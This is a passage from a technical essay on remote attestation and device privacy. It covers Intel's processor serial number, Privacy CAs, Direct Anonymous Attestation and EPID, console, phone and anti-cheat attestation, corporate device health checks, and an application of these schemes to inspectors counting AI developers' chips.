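If every report came with the same permanent key, a bank could track a customer's PC even if it relied on an outside verifier and never saw her hashes. Two websites could also compare records and discover that they had the same visitor. Intel, a founder of the TCPA, had already seen how people react to a permanent identifier in a PC.

In January 1999 Intel disclosed that its Pentium III processor would carry a serial number that software could read. *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (High, 2000), an Intel spokesman's briefing for PC makers, recommended that companies use the number to track their machines and that online shoppers use it in addition to passwords. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, the group's Barry Steinhardt compared the serial number to a Social Security number that would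 follow people online. Three privacy groups organised a boycott. Intel responded with a control program that left the number off by default, but a boycott leader quoted in CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) objected that PC makers, not Intel, controlled the setting.

Intel announced in May 2000 that its next processor would have no serial number. According to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), the company denied giving in to privacy groups and said newer technologies, such as the TCPA's, suited the purpose better. Microsoft told The Register it knew of no software company that had used the number.

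A TPM could identify a PC more reliably than the Pentium III's serial number did. A PC's owner could alter the software that reported the serial number, but nobody can use a TPM's permanent key without that TPM.

### Pseudonyms from a Privacy CA

The manufacturer normally installs the permanent key, called the endorsement key, and signs a certificate stating that its public half belongs to a genuine TPM. TPM 1.x uses the private half only for decryption, so that this key doesn't sign quotes. Separate attestation keys sign them instead. A TPM can make a virtually unlimited number of attestation keys, so an owner could use one for her bank and another for a bookshop.

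A new attestation key proves nothing by itself, because anyone can generate a key pair in software. TPM 1.1 therefore relied on a Privacy CA, a certificate authority that checks the endorsement key and certifies an attestation key under a pseudonym. Lee-Thorp sets out the exchange:

1. The owner asks for a new identity. The TPM makes an attestation key pair and uses the new private key to sign a statement containing the public key, a label and the name of the chosen Privacy CA.
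2. The PC's software adds the endorsement certificate and the certificates for the PC's design and assembly. It encrypts everything so that only the Privacy CA can read it.
3. The Privacy CA checks the certificates and the signature, and confirms that the request names it and not some other authority.
4. It issues a certificate for the attestation key and encrypts it with a one-time key. It then encrypts the one-time key, together with a hash of the attestation key, to the TPM's endorsement key.
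5. The TPM decrypts this second package. It releases the one-time key only if the hash matches one of its own attestation keys.
6. The PC's software uses the one-time key to decrypt the certificate.

Step 5 prevents two kinds of fraud. In the first, someone copies another PC's endorsement certificate, but they can't decrypt the reply. In the second, the owner of a genuine TPM submits a key she made in software, which she could copy to any number of machines. Her TPM decrypts the reply, finds in it the hash of a key the TPM doesn't hold, and releases nothing.

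The bank receives the pseudonym's certificate but not the endorsement key. The Privacy CA sees both, and Balfe and colleagues point out that it can link every pseudonym it certifies to a specific machine. If it shares its records with the bank, the bank can make the same links. The owner could spread her pseudonyms over several authorities, but they might also collude.

Running a Privacy CA was also an unattractive business. An owner who wants no two visits linked needs a new certificate for each one, so the authority has to be secure and always online. If a million PCs each made twenty visits a day, it would issue about 230 certificates a second. It would also rely on other authorities to check the TPM and the PC properly, and nobody had defined who would pay if one of them made a mistake and a bank lost money. Certificate authorities normally publish policies that limit their liability,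 but these are costly to write, and in 2008 Balfe and colleagues knew of none for trusted computing. These burdens may help explain why there was still no public Privacy CA when Garrett wrote in 2013.

### A signature on a secret the issuer never sees

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen proposed Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) in 2004. A TPM contacts an issuer once to obtain a credential. It can then prove to any verifier that it holds a credential, without showing which one. *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2008) describes the protocol in two stages, joining and signing.

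To join, the TPM chooses a secret number $f$. It needs the issuer's signature on $f$, but if the issuer learned $f$ it could recognise the TPM later. The TPM therefore hides $f$ with a random number $v'$ and sends only the result. In slightly simplified form:

$$U = R^{f} S^{v'} \bmod n$$

Here $R$, $S$ and $n$ belong to the issuer's public key. The issuer has to make sure that $U$ came from a genuine TPM, so it encrypts a random number to the endorsement key and the TPM answers with a hash of $U$ and the decrypted number. The issuer then finds numbers $A$, $e$ and $v''$ that satisfy

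$$Z = A^{e}\, U\, S^{v''} \bmod n$$

where $Z$ is also part of the public key. Only the issuer can do this for a new $U$, because only the issuer knows the prime factors of $n$. The TPM adds $v'$ and $v''$ to get $v$, which leaves it with

$$Z = A^{e} R^{f} S^{v} \bmod n$$

This is an issuer's signature on the secret $f$, which the issuer has never seen. It has the same form as the property certificates in the previous section, with $f$ in place of the PC's configuration.

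The issuer knows which TPM it enrolled because it has seen the endorsement key, but it can't recognise that TPM's later signatures.

To sign, the TPM calculates a pseudonym

$$N = \zeta^{f} \bmod \Gamma$$

from a base $\zeta$ (zeta) and a public prime $\Gamma$ (gamma). With help from the PC's software, it then gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows an $f$ with the issuer's signature on it, and that the same $f$ produced $N$. The proof also covers a message, usually the public half of a new attestation key. The TPM has now certified its own attestation key, which can sign quotes as usual, and the issuer took no part.

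The TPM is a slow chip, so the PC does most of the calculation. The PC can't produce a valid proof without the TPM, but dishonest software on the PC could reveal the owner's identity. Her network connection could also reveal it, because DAA doesn't hide the connection.

### Two verifiers and two PCs

The base $\zeta$ determines which visits a verifier can link. The PC and the verifier agree either to derive $\zeta$ from the verifier's name or to have the PC choose it at random.

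For a small example, let $\Gamma$ be 23. Anna's PC has the secret 5 and Ben's has 9. The bank's name gives the base 2 and the bookshop's gives 3.

| Visit | Base $\zeta$ | Pseudonym $N$ | What the verifier can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna to the bank, Monday | 2 | 9 | A genuine TPM |
| Anna to the bank, Tuesday | 2 | 9 | The same TPM as on Monday |
| Ben to the bank | 2 | 6 | A different TPM |
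| Anna to the bookshop | 3 | 13 | A genuine TPM, with no link to the bank's 9 |
| Anna to the bookshop, random base | 13 | 4 | A genuine TPM |
| Anna to the bookshop, another random base | 18 | 3 | A genuine TPM, perhaps a new one |

As in the previous section's example, only full-sized numbers would keep the secrets safe from trial and error.

The verifier must not be able to pick the base freely. If the bookshop could choose 4, which is the bank's base squared, Anna's PC would send it 12. Squaring the bank's 9 also leaves a remainder of 12, so the bank and the bookshop could recognise her PC. DAA prevents this by computing the base as a hash of the verifier's name, since nobody can arrange for two hashes to be related in this way.

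Two verifiers that use the same name get the same base, and so the same pseudonym for each PC. Smyth and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem. The original protocol derived the issuer's base when a PC joined in the same way as it derived a verifier's base when the PC signed. If the bank is also the issuer, as an online service that enrolls its own customers might be, it sees the pseudonym 9 alongside Anna's endorsement key when she joins, and recognises her by it whenever she visits.

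Their fix is to put a 0 before the name when hashing it for joining and a 1 when hashing it for signing. If the bank's joining base becomes 6, the bank sees the pseudonym 2 when Anna joins and 9 when she visits. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015), in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, later used an automated tool to show that the corrected protocol meets their definition of privacy. The security proof that came with DAA in 2004 had not revealed the flaw.

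Anna's control over linking also depends on the bank, which could refuse random bases and leave her to choose between a permanent pseudonym and another bank.

### Blacklisting a stolen secret

If someone extracts $f$ and the credential from a TPM, software can imitate that chip perfectly. TPMs offer only limited resistance to extraction, and Smyth and colleagues cite a hardware attack by Tarnovsky that extracted keys from a chip's protected memory.

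Verifiers can easily block a secret that becomes public. Suppose Anna's secret, 5, appears on the internet. Verifiers add it to a blacklist, and for each visit they raise the base to the power of 5 and compare the result with the pseudonym. The bank gets 9, and the bookshop, using the random base 13, gets 4. Both results match the pseudonyms, so both verifiers reject the visits. Publication also exposes Anna's past visits, because any verifier that kept its records can run the same test on them.

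A careful thief would keep the stolen secret private and could use it to run a thousand imitation TPMs. With random bases, the bank would see a thousand unrelated chips that all looked genuine. Deriving the base from the bank's name would make them all send the same pseudonym, 9. The bank could then limit how often it accepts one pseudonym, perhaps to ten times a day, or ban 9 altogether. The ban wouldn't help the bookshop, because the same secret produces the pseudonym 13 there.

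A Privacy CA could handle this case better in one respect, because it knows the endorsement key behind each request and can refuse to certify more pseudonyms for a chip that asks for too many. Balfe and colleagues doubted that authorities would agree on a limit. They also thought an authority might hesitate to announce a suspected theft, because it could be sued if it was wrong.

### From DAA to Intel's EPID

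TPM 1.2 chips had to support the original form of DAA, which uses the large numbers of RSA cryptography. In *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation*, Brickell, Chen and Li (2008) presented a version based on pairings, a kind of calculation on elliptic curves that works with much shorter numbers. TPM 2.0 supports an elliptic-curve form. The pseudonym still combines the secret with a base, but the base is a point on a curve.

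Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, call DAA one of the few complex cryptographic protocols from recent theory to be deployed in the real world. Smyth and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 million computers had a TPM 1.2, which included DAA. They also cite a claim that owners had turned on only 5% of the chips, and suspected that even fewer were in active use. An owner with a working TPM still needed an issuer, and in *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), Intel recalls noticing a lack of services for general-purpose TPM attestation.

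Intel could be the issuer for its own processors. Its scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), extends DAA with a better way to revoke stolen secrets. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) describes two blacklists. One holds published secrets, as in DAA, and the other holds signatures that the issuer believes came from a stolen secret, even if nobody knows what the secret is.

Suppose the film industry finds a decryption key in a piracy program and traces it to a visit with the base 13 and the pseudonym 4. The issuer puts this pair on the second list. Every chip must now prove, without revealing its secret, that raising 13 to the power of that secret does not give 4. Ben's PC can prove this because his secret gives 3, but nobody using Anna's stolen secret can, at any verifier and with any base. The proof takes more computation with each entry on the list, and the issuer can add an entry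 only after somebody catches the thief misusing the secret.

Even with this list, Brickell and Li proposed a linkable signature for one kind of request, in which a device asks a server for its only key for decrypting films. With unlinkable signatures, a thief with a single stolen secret could collect many keys by posing as many devices. If the server later found one of those keys in a piracy program, it couldn't tell which other keys the thief had. The owner loses little privacy by using a linkable signature here, because each device makes this request only once.

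Intel claims in *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* that more than 2.5 billion EPID credentials had been issued since 2008. This is a marketing document, and many of those credentials may never have signed anything for an outside verifier. Intel also ran a free service that used EPID to attest enclaves in its SGX processors. Developers had to choose between random signatures and name-based ones, which are linkable, and Intel advised that the name-based mode protected better against compromise.

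DAA's inventors had tried to keep third parties out of everyday attestation, but with Intel's service, verifiers sent each EPID quote to Intel to be checked online. Large companies asked to run attestation themselves, and in 2018 Intel released software that let them. It uses ECDSA, an ordinary signature algorithm, with certificates that Intel issues for each platform. A verifier that receives the same certificate twice can therefore tell that both quotes came from the same machine.

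Intel's *Orientation Guide* gives four reasons for the change. Some data centres have no internet access while they are running. Some companies don't want an outsider making trust decisions for them, and some distributed applications work better without a single point of verification. Other customers had requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy. A company checking its own servers usually wants to know exactly which one has a problem, and anonymity makes that harder.

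Intel dropped EPID from its newer server processors and closed the EPID service on 2 April 2025. It said that many of the products using EPID were no longer supported and that newer ones used only ECDSA. As SGX attestation moved from people's PCs to companies' servers, the main reason for hiding a chip's identity disappeared.

### Counting AI chips without exposing the fleet

Hiding a chip's identity could matter again if outsiders inspect AI companies. An inspector counting a developer's chips needs to tell them apart, and the simplest way is to give each chip a permanent identity. But rival developers would like to know how many chips each other has, which sites hold them, and when chips move or arrive. Anyone who obtained the inspector's records could learn much of this from the permanent identities.

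Random bases would protect the developer but make the count worthless. Suppose a developer declares 1,000 chips but has secretly moved 200 of them elsewhere. If 200 of the remaining 800 sign twice, the inspector receives 1,000 valid signatures and can't find the duplicates. This is Brickell and Li's film-key problem, except that the cheater is the owner instead of a thief. If the base were derived from the inspector's name, both signatures from the same chip would share a pseudonym, and the inspector would count 800.

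A name can include a date, which gives a further option:

| Source of the base | Count chips in one inspection | Follow a chip to the next inspection | Match records with another inspector's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | No | No |
| Inspector's name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspector's name and the date | Yes | No | No |
| One name for all inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The name with the date comes closest to satisfying both the inspector and the developer. Each chip has one pseudonym during an inspection and a new one at the next, so old records don't show where a chip went. The developer could also collect the signatures from all its sites and deliver them together. It can't forge any signatures, and the inspector would learn the total number of chips without learning how many each site holds.

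The inspector would give up a lot in return. If the developer replaced 100 chips between March and June, the two counts would match and the inspector could not tell that the original 100 had gone. All sites would have to answer in the same short period with the same base, or the developer could move chips between sites and have them counted twice. The inspector would not know where any particular chip was, and could not detect a chip that never answered, whatever base was used.

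Stolen secrets would also be harder to deal with. A name-based pseudonym limits each stolen secret to one false chip, but a ban on that pseudonym would stop working when the date changed. EPID's list of suspect signatures would solve this because it works for any base, but it would also let the inspector cheat. He could add an honest chip's March signature to the list in June and see which chip failed the proof, which would link that chip's two pseudonyms. The developer would therefore need some control over what went on the list.

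The count also depends on an honest issuer. Smyth and colleagues note that a dishonest issuer can defeat linking by providing a new credential for every signature. The natural issuer for an AI chip is its manufacturer, so a developer that designs its own chips could give one chip as many identities as it liked. If the developer buys its chips, the manufacturer probably knows the size of the fleet from its sales records, and pseudonyms can't hide that size from the manufacturer.

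The inspector would still learn the total, since that is the purpose of the inspection. Companies would have to trust the inspector not to reveal it to rivals, and the Privacy CA was unpopular because it required the same kind of trust. A promise of secrecy may be easier to enforce against an inspector of a few large companies than against an authority serving millions of PC owners, because each company can negotiate the terms and has the money to enforce them.

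## Game consoles, phone apps and online games

Attestation against a device's owner took hold mainly in game consoles, phone apps and online games. The companies that make them have to allow for cheating by customers, just as an inspector who counts an AI developer's chips has to allow for cheating by the developer. These companies avoid the problem that defeated attestation on ordinary PCs, where someone had to judge an arbitrary machine, because they decide in advance which software counts as genuine.

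### The Xbox 360 and the Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox 360, released in November 2005, runs only software that Microsoft has signed. Its processor contains a small program that nobody can rewrite. When the console starts, this program checks Microsoft's signature on the next piece of boot code. The checks continue up to a hypervisor, which blocks unsigned programs. This is secure boot, but the owner can't turn it off or add her own key.

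Each processor also has its own key, which the factory burns into tiny fuses. The console uses this key to encrypt the file that holds its online identity, so another console can't impersonate it just by copying the file. Some updates burn more fuses, which stops older boot code from starting. Fedora's file signatures don't block older versions in this way.

To play online, a console has to identify itself to Microsoft and run current system software. Microsoft's servers can also make it run a short check and return the result, which is a simple form of attestation. If Microsoft detects a modified console, it bans that console's identity, and the owner can then use the console only offline. In November 2009 Microsoft banned a large number of consoles at once, as many as a million by some press estimates.

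In one popular hack, hobbyists rewrote the DVD drive's firmware so that it reported a copied disc as an original. They didn't change the signed software, so every signature was correct when the processor ran an unmodified game from a pirated disc. Another hack, published in 2011, used a cheap circuit to slow the processor and send a pulse to its reset line just as it compared two hashes. With the right timing, the processor accepted the wrong boot code, and the console would then run any code. Some owners of hacked consoles got back online by using identity files from consoles that Microsoft hadn't banned.

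The Xbox One followed in 2013 with a separate security processor built into its main chip. In *Platform Attestation in Consumer Devices*, Niemi, Nayani and colleagues trace Microsoft's Pluton, a security processor in some newer PCs, to this hardware. The console's designers treated the owner as an attacker with plenty of time and a soldering iron. They wanted breaking the console to cost more than an owner could save on games, though they didn't expect to make it unbreakable. From 2016, owners could also switch the console to a developer mode and run their own programs, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack it. For more than a decade after launch, no public hack let owners start altered system software.

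Palladium's engineers argued in their paper that one unprotected copy of a film defeats the protection. That argument doesn't apply to console games, because any PC can play an unprotected film but a pirated game runs only on a modified console. Each person who wants pirated games has to repeat the hardware attack or pay someone to do it.

### What a phone app's server receives

A bank can't sell its customers a closed machine, so its app relies on the company that makes the phone or its operating system. In all the systems that Niemi and colleagues surveyed, that company runs a central service that does the checking, and the bank receives the result.

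On Android the main service is Google's Play Integrity, the successor to SafetyNet. A check for a payment would go roughly like this:

1. The bank's server creates a nonce for this payment and sends it to the app.
2. The app asks Google's software on the phone for an attestation. A protected part of the processor signs evidence about how the phone started and which app is asking. A second program, DroidGuard, looks for signs that someone has tampered with the system. Google sends a fresh, deliberately obscure version of it for each check.
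3. The phone sends all the evidence to Google, which returns an encrypted verdict.
4. The app passes the verdict to the bank's server, which checks the nonce and decides whether to allow the payment.

Google's *Integrity verdicts* lists what the bank can learn. One field gives the app's name and version and shows whether they match what Google distributes. Another shows whether the user got the app from Google's store. A third describes the phone with up to three labels, two of which the developer has to request. On phones with Android 13 or later, they mean:

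| Label | What Google vouches for |
|---|---|
| Basic integrity | The check ran on a physical Android device, but its operating system may be unverified |
| Device integrity | The phone is genuine and certified, its bootloader is locked, and it runs a certified manufacturer's system |
| Strong integrity | All of the above, and every part of the system has had a security update in the last year |

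A rooted phone, whose owner has taken full control of the operating system, doesn't qualify for the two higher labels. It can still get the basic label if its secure hardware provides an attestation. The bank doesn't receive the system's hashes, and according to Niemi and colleagues, Google doesn't disclose how it turns the evidence into a verdict.

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimates that the rule introduced in May 2025, which requires a software update within the past year, would reduce "strong" responses by about 14.5%. A bank that required the "strong" label would therefore turn away many customers with genuine phones. Because there are several labels, it can instead accept an older phone for checking a balance and ask for more proof before a large transfer.

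Android also offers key attestation, which doesn't need a verdict from Google. An app creates a key in the phone's secure hardware and receives a chain of certificates describing the key and the phone. These can include the system's patch level and the key used to verify the system at startup. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* advises developers not to trust the result fully unless every certificate is valid and the chain ends at Google's root key. The developer's server has to make these checks itself and decide which systems to accept.

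Few developers have taken on that work. *KeyDroid* (2025), a large study of how Android apps store keys, found that apps requested attestation for only 0.98% of the keys they created. The server also needs maintenance. Google introduced a new root certificate in February 2026, and as Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* explains, many phones began using only the new certificate on 10 April. A server that recognised only the old certificate would have rejected those phones. Developers who used Play Integrity didn't need to do anything.

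With Apple's App Attest, an app creates a key pair in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's devices. Apple then certifies that a genuine copy of the app on a genuine device holds the private key. The app's server checks the certificate once and stores the public key. For each later request, the server sends a new challenge, and the device signs a hash of the challenge and the request. A counter that rises with every signature helps the server detect replayed requests.

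Apple gives no guarantee for App Attest if an attacker has compromised the operating system, according to Niemi and colleagues. App Attest also doesn't show that the phone's owner approved anything. *I-HITL* (2026) points out that an app can't require Face ID before its App Attest key is used, but an Android app can require the user to authenticate before its key is used.

Both companies also let developers store information about a phone without receiving a permanent identifier for it. Apple stores two bits per device for each developer, and Google is testing a version with three. A game could set one bit to mean "banned for cheating" and still read it after the player deletes the app or, on Android, resets the phone. Like an Xbox ban, this attaches the penalty to the hardware.

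### How people get past the phone checks

Early on, app developers often made SafetyNet less effective by using it incorrectly. In *SafetyNOT*, Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi (2021) found that more than half of the apps they analysed checked the result on the phone instead of on a server, so anyone who could modify the app could remove the check. They found no app that used SafetyNet entirely correctly.

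Since May 2025, Google has required proof from the phone's hardware for all its labels on Android 13 and later, which makes the evidence harder to fake. An attacker who changes what the software reports should therefore fail unless he also has a working attestation key.

Some of those keys have leaked. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how someone can copy a manufacturer's attestation key and install it on another device. The second device then produces attestations that look valid until Google revokes the key. Android requires many phones to share a key so that it can't identify any one of them. Revoking a leaked key can therefore affect honest owners too, and Google sometimes uses other evidence to give their phones a temporary verdict. Newer phones receive short-lived certificates over the internet instead of relying on a long-lived key from the factory. Google has required this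 method since Android 15, but older phones will remain in use for years.

A server can reduce the damage by recording the phone it first dealt with and accepting later attestations only from that phone. A key stolen from a different phone model then doesn't help an attacker take over an existing account, although it could still help him open a new one.

An attacker can also leave the check intact and forward its challenge to a phone that passes. Niemi and colleagues found that the services they surveyed had practically no protection against this, because the evidence isn't tied to the connection that carries it. Google offers a partial defence by reporting a level for how often a phone has requested verdicts in the last hour. The top level starts at 51 standard requests from the same app, so a single phone answering for hundreds of others would reach it.

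It is hard to say how often these attacks succeed. Writing for Google, Elliott and Lynch (2025) claim in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps, but they give no method or definition. Developers who adopt Play Integrity may also take more care over security, so the difference may not be due to attestation alone. Even if the figure is right, it measures abuse of the apps, not the share of modified phones that pass attestation.

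### The secure phone that fails the check

GrapheneOS is an independent version of Android focused on security and privacy. It runs on Google's Pixel phones with a locked bootloader, and the phone verifies the system at every start. But it can't get the "device integrity" label, because it isn't a manufacturer's certified system. An older certified system can get the label even without recent security updates.

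This is close to the lock-in that Schoen feared in 2003, and the software a service refuses may be safer than what it accepts. Google replies that Play Integrity blocks nobody, since developers decide what to do with the verdict, and that certified phones have passed hundreds of compatibility tests. Those tests are a fair reason to expect apps to work on those phones, but they don't show that an uncertified system is dangerous.

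In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, Doctorow (2012) distinguished two ways to use a security chip. Under "lockdown" the machine starts only software that its maker has approved, as an Xbox does. Under "certainty" the owner chooses whose signatures to trust, and the chip gives her an accurate report of what is running. A Pixel with GrapheneOS comes close to giving its owner the second, but she still can't choose whose signatures her bank will accept.

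GrapheneOS therefore asks banks, in its *attestation compatibility guide*, to use key attestation directly and accept its signing keys. The list of keys has 21 entries, one for each supported model. A bank that uses it doesn't need the hash of each release, only a new entry when GrapheneOS supports another phone. The bank can also require a recent patch level. But it is hard to persuade a bank to do extra work for a small group of customers.

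IlSoftware.it's *GrapheneOS rompe il muro delle banche* reports the project's estimate that about twelve banking apps now explicitly allow GrapheneOS. Some of them adopted key attestation, and others removed or changed a check. The project also estimates that about 90% of banking apps already work on GrapheneOS, so most banks evidently don't require a certified phone. But users can't make contactless payments with Google Pay, according to Punto Informatico's *GrapheneOS*, which also reports that the project alleges Play Integrity breaks the European Union's competition rules.

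A group of European companies has proposed UnifiedAttestation, a rival to Play Integrity. The phone maker Volla and its partners would test and certify one another's systems, according to Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?* GrapheneOS opposes this too, because phone makers would still be approving their own products and could exclude others. I think the objection is sound, though a bank that keeps its own list could exclude people just as easily. GrapheneOS's method mainly stops one company's decision from applying to every bank.

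### Google's attempt to bring the idea to browsers

Google's 2023 Web Environment Integrity proposal would have given websites a form of attestation similar to what phone apps had. An outside attester, such as the maker of the operating system, would have vouched for the browser's environment. Its stated aims included detecting bots and fake advertising clicks. After the protests described earlier, Google dropped the proposal that November and turned to a narrower feature for media that Android apps show in embedded web pages.

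A phone app reaches its users through a store whose owner can define what a genuine copy is, but no company has that role on the web. Several companies make browsers, anyone can modify an open-source one, and rival browser makers, including Mozilla and Brave, publicly rejected the proposal. Google could have added the feature to Chrome without their consent, but it would have had to defend a new restriction on websites that people were used to opening with any software they liked.

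Phones may bring a similar check to the web by another route. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* reports GrapheneOS's complaint about reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used test for telling people from bots. In some situations, a user may have to scan a code with a certified Android phone or an Apple device before a site lets her in. She then needs approved hardware even though the computer she is browsing on doesn't attest to anything.

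### PC games that require a TPM

Online games have had more success with attestation on PCs than Google had with browsers. Cheating programs had moved into the Windows kernel, and some loaded before Windows did, which let them hide from a game's own checks. Secure boot makes it harder for cheats to load before Windows because it blocks unsigned startup code. The TPM can prove what the PC loaded, and publishers could use its permanent key to ban a machine instead of just an account.

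Riot Games began requiring a TPM and Secure Boot for its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11 in 2021. *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* launched with the same requirements in October and November 2025. Activision, which publishes *Call of Duty*, announced remote attestation for *Black Ops 7* through Microsoft's Azure service. Niemi and colleagues describe how that service turns a TPM's evidence into a signed report that is easier to use than hashes and logs.

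Schoen had accepted that owner override would rule out this kind of check. But the players who benefit from the check also own PCs. Many of them want the publisher to verify strangers' machines and are willing to have their own verified in return, which was rarely true of people who wanted to watch a film.

The publisher needs to know much less than a bank that wants to judge a whole PC. It can support only Windows, rely on Microsoft's signatures for the startup process, and use its own anti-cheat program to watch the system afterwards, so it doesn't need a reference value for every printer driver. This simpler approach excludes players on other systems, and neither of the 2025 games ran on Linux at release.

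The effect of secure boot on cheating is poorly documented. Electronic Arts, which publishes *Battlefield 6*, reported that its anti-cheat system stopped about 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper in the first days of a public test in August 2025. Players still met cheaters in that test. The count includes everything the system stopped, so it doesn't show how much secure boot contributed. The success rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many attempts went unnoticed.

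Some cheaters bypass the measured software with an add-in card that reads the game's memory directly and sends it to a second computer, where the cheating program runs. PCs have a protection against such cards, but in December 2025 Riot disclosed that some motherboards reported it as active before it was fully working. Owners needed new firmware to fix this. A verifier that relied on the motherboard's report would have accepted those machines.

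### Four conditions for success against an owner

The cases that worked have much in common, and the browser proposal lacked the first condition:

| Condition | Consoles | Phone apps | PC games | Browsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm defines the accepted software | Microsoft | Apple or Google | The publisher, with Microsoft for startup | Nobody |
| That firm or a partner verifies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planned |
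| Refusing costs the owner a valued service | Online play | Some banking and payments | The game | Possibly many websites |
| One false acceptance costs little | A pirate or a cheater | Usually one abusive account | A cheater | Usually one bot |

The first condition holds by design on an Xbox or an iPhone, where the hardware's maker also controls the operating system. On Android it depends more on market power. Manufacturers can build their own versions, but they need a licence from Google to include its apps. It's FOSS reports in *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* that GrapheneOS accuses Google of using that licence to discourage manufacturers from working with GrapheneOS. Whether or not this is true, the licence gives Google influence that a technical standard would not. The games rely on Microsoft's similar position on PCs.

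Having the same firm do the verification is a design choice that follows easily from the first condition. A company that builds the software knows what result to expect and has the records to recognise its own keys. Using the platform's verdict is also much cheaper for a publisher or a bank than maintaining a list.

The pressure on owners to attest comes mainly from a service's market power. Cryptography can't force an owner to attest, but she may agree to if her friends play a game that requires it or her bank has closed its branches. A popular service therefore has more leverage than a new one, and a small bank that rejects unusual phones may lose customers to a competitor.

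The last condition comes from the kind of service, though design can help. Suppose 1% of players cheat and a match has 64 players chosen at random. The chance that a match contains at least one cheater is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%$$

If attestation and bans keep out nine cheaters in ten, the share of cheaters falls to about 0.1% and the chance falls to about 6%. Players would notice the difference, even though one cheater in ten still gets through. Per-device keys and bans help limit the damage from each failure, because breaking one console doesn't automatically break the rest. A bank can likewise limit the damage from fraud by capping transfers and refunding customers. An inspector looking for a single hidden AI training run can't tolerate failures in the same way, because one machine that wrongly passes could be the one used for that run.

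## Company computers and cloud servers

When a company checks its own laptops or servers, it doesn't have to worry about the owner cheating. It wants to find malware and missed updates, so a false report would mainly hurt the company itself. An employee might want to get around the rules, but the company can discipline her or take the laptop back.

### A laptop asks for the company's files

Microsoft released a toolkit for attesting PCs with Windows 8 in 2012. According to Niemi and colleagues, the toolkit checked the signatures and the registers but left each company to interpret the log. Microsoft later added a service, Device Health Attestation, that interprets the log for them.

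Suppose an employee at home tries to open a file on her company's network. Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health* sets out what happens:

1. While the laptop starts, its firmware and Windows record each step in the TPM's registers and in a log. They record security settings as well as the hashes of files.
2. The laptop sends the register values and the log to an attestation service in Microsoft's cloud.
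3. The service replays the log, compares the result with the registers, and checks that the attestation key comes from a genuine TPM.
4. It works out from the log which security features were on, and returns a report.
5. The laptop passes the report to Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, which applies rules that the company's administrators have chosen.
6. Conditional access, the system that controls entry to the company's services, lets the employee in or turns her away.

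Microsoft also acts as the Privacy CA for the laptop's attestation key, which fills one of the gaps Garrett listed in 2013, at least for Windows.

A report could become outdated if the laptop restarted with different software. Niemi and colleagues describe how the Windows protocol guards against this with a boot counter, much as Sailer and colleagues had proposed for Linux. The management server accepts a stored report only with a new quote showing that the laptop hasn't restarted since.

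### Why a few facts are enough

Citrix, which sells software for managing company devices, lists 19 items that the health service verifies. Most are settings or simple facts about how the PC started, and a company can act on a handful of them:

| Fact | Why a company might require it |
|---|---|
| Secure Boot is on | The firmware refuses unsigned startup code |
| BitLocker is on | A thief can't read the disk |
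| Kernel debugging is off | A debugger could change Windows while it runs |
| Test signing is off | Windows won't accept drivers signed only for testing |
| The early antimalware driver loaded | It can check other drivers as they start |

The service derives these facts with rules. In an example from Microsoft, the rule for Secure Boot searches the log for the entry that records this setting. If it finds exactly one entry and its value is 1, it reports "true". Otherwise it reports "false", so a log with a missing entry doesn't pass.

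A Windows update may change the hashes of the kernel and dozens of drivers, but Secure Boot stays on. The company's rule therefore stays the same, whereas a list of hashes would need new entries. Secure Boot and a similar Windows feature for drivers have already checked the files' signatures on the laptop, so the service only has to confirm that these features were on.

Signatures alone would also accept an old boot manager with a known flaw, as Fedora's file signatures do. The health report therefore includes the boot manager's security version number, and a company can set a minimum version.

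Niemi and colleagues note that the measurements stop with the drivers that load early in startup, so malware that arrives later doesn't affect the report. The report also depends on trustworthy firmware, since the firmware records whether Secure Boot was on. Altered firmware could falsely record that it was on, and only a verifier who knew the correct value of PCR 0 would notice. Garrett says the firmware's own log entries depend heavily on the vendor and are largely undescribed, so few companies are likely to check them closely.

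This is a reasonable compromise for a company, which has other ways to detect malware on a running laptop. It wouldn't be enough for a verifier who needed to know which programs the laptop had run.

### How Google decides what a server should be running

Cloud providers can be much stricter with their servers because they choose all the software that should start on them. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the company produces its reference values. One server may contain several chips that measure software independently, such as one for the main processor and another for a network card. For each server, Google keeps a record of the software it intends to install and a model of the hardware, which it updates when a technician swaps a part.

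Google's management system uses these two records to generate a policy for that one server. The policy lists each measuring chip's unique identity and expected firmware, along with the expected measurement for each stage of startup. Google signs the policy and generates a new one whenever it changes the server's intended hardware or software.

The earlier example, with ten components and five acceptable versions of each, required 50 reference values. A policy like Google's would need only ten for a given server, because each component has one intended version on that server. A different server may need another ten, but software generates them all from records Google already keeps to run the fleet.

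The job scheduler, which assigns work to servers, acts as a verifier. Before it gives a server any work, it sends nonces to the measuring chips and compares their signed answers with the policy. The server stores its own policy, so the scheduler doesn't depend on a central database that might be down. Google signs the policy, so a compromised server can't alter it without invalidating the signature. The server also can't go back to a policy that Google has withdrawn, because the scheduler has a list of those.

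### Updates that don't lock the machine

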